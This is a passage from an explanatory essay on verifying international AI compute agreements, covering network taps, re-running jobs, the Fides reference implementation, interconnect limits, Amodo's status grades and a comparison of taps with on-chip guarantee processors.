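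The software that decides whether a re-run job was allowed is harder to open-source. It reads the prover's prompts, answers and possibly model weights, so the prover will want to inspect it and control how much it can report. But publishing it would help cheaters, as with FlexHEG's workload classifier. The tap system partly solves this because the hashes commit the prover to its old records, which the verifier can screen again years later with better software. A cheater would have to guess today what that software will detect.

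Accelerator vendors could help by publishing exactly how their chips round numbers. The system may not need them to, because researchers have already modelled some of NVIDIA's arithmetic circuits from the outside. Still, asking NVIDIA for its rounding rules would be a much smaller request than asking for its firmware or RTL to be published.

### What Fides can demonstrate in software

*Fides* is an anonymous open-source project that describes itself as a reference implementation of a tap for checking that accelerators run only inference. It has had no independent review, but anyone can run its code and its 108 automated tests.

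In its main demonstration, a simulated device claims to do only inference but slips in a secret training step during each reporting period. The device commits to a log of its activity, and the verifier then asks to see a random sample. Each period gives the verifier about a 46% chance of catching the cheat. After ten periods the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.46)^10 ≈ 99.8%.

In the run the project describes, the verifier caught the device in the third period. This shows that the sampling arithmetic, signatures and tamper-evident records can work together. The code could also save other developers time, or help them find disagreements in a protocol before anyone builds hardware.

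But *Fides* uses made-up activity logs and doesn't connect to a real accelerator or read real network traffic. Its design also takes the log from the prover's own machine, while a network tap records traffic from outside. A dishonest prover could leave the training step out of the log, and a valid signature would then prove only that the log hadn't changed since it was signed.

The same problem limits the project's second method, a cryptographic proof that a forbidden operation is absent from the log. It caught the cheat in all 20 trials, but it can't show that the log is complete. *Fides* acknowledges that whoever sets up the proof system might also be able to forge proofs, and that the project's training detector isn't designed to withstand a determined opponent.

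### Plan A and Amodo's status report

*Fides* takes its task from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors call it Plan A because they recommend it, and they stress that it isn't a prediction. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The plan therefore can't take China's compliance for granted.

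A supplement on verification argues that the deal is only as strong as each side's ability to check compliance without trusting the other. It combines taps and re-running with memory wipes and the removal of the fast network that connects racks of accelerators. Without that network, a rack can still be used to answer prompts, but training a large model across racks becomes difficult. If a rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, a one-terabyte training update would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. Developers could compress the updates or send them less often, so it is uncertain how much the limit would slow training.

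MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that interconnect limits separated training from inference in its experiments. They also reveal less than taps do, because the verifier measures only how much data moves and how fast.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has graded progress on the 17 engineering workstreams that the tap-and-re-run approach needs. *Fides* summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. That makes 18, so the summary must contain a mistake. *Fides* and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* between them identify the status of 12 individual workstreams:

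| Status | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Methods for re-running jobs; workarounds that make inference reproducible |
| Not started | New kinds of tap and bandwidth limits; fully reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; attacks to test the re-running methods |
| Not on track | Security of the re-run facility's servers; reporting of results; installation of taps; physical security and audits; wardens against side channels |
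| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Most active work is on algorithms. Work that would reassure a rival state's inspectors, such as installing taps securely and trying to defeat the system, is behind or hasn't begun. Lucid Computing reads the report the same way, though it has some incentive to point out the gap because it is proposing a test facility.

Some of that work is under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot should show whether taps fit equipment that data centres already own. Lucid operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Neither project can show how the system would hold up when a government controls the building.

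Plan A also has to deal with hidden data centres. If there were 10 million AI chips in the world and governments failed to trace 1% of them, 100,000 would be missing, as many as in the cluster used for the gateway's cost estimate. They would presumably be scattered among many owners, so a government couldn't easily gather them all. But *AI 2040*'s team had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about them.

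### Taps compared with hardware on the chip

A tap records what happened but can't enforce rules on a chip. The gateway's warden could cut the data centre's connection, but the accelerators behind it would keep computing. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could block a forbidden job, which is a serious advantage for a state that fears its rival will openly break an agreement and race ahead. A tap is easier to accept for a state that fears a foreign off-switch in its data centres.

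Taps can also work with chips that are already installed, without any redesign by the vendor. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months once engineers have developed it. Petrie and Aarne estimated that integrated guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips. This comparison slightly favours taps because it leaves out the time needed to finish and test them, but taps would probably still be in place first.

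In exchange, taps require much more from the data centre's owner, who must store huge amounts of data and keep records good enough to repeat old calculations. Somebody also has to watch the cables, doors and power lines for as long as the agreement lasts. A guarantee processor in a good enclosure would need fewer visits, although nobody has shown that an enclosure can keep out a state.

Taps are poorly suited to export control. A government that sells 1,000 chips to a private company abroad can't easily put guards and a re-run facility in the buyer's building, and a smuggler would move the chips somewhere without a tap, whereas an attestation key travels with the chip. Taps make more sense for large, declared data centres whose owners have agreed to let inspectors in.
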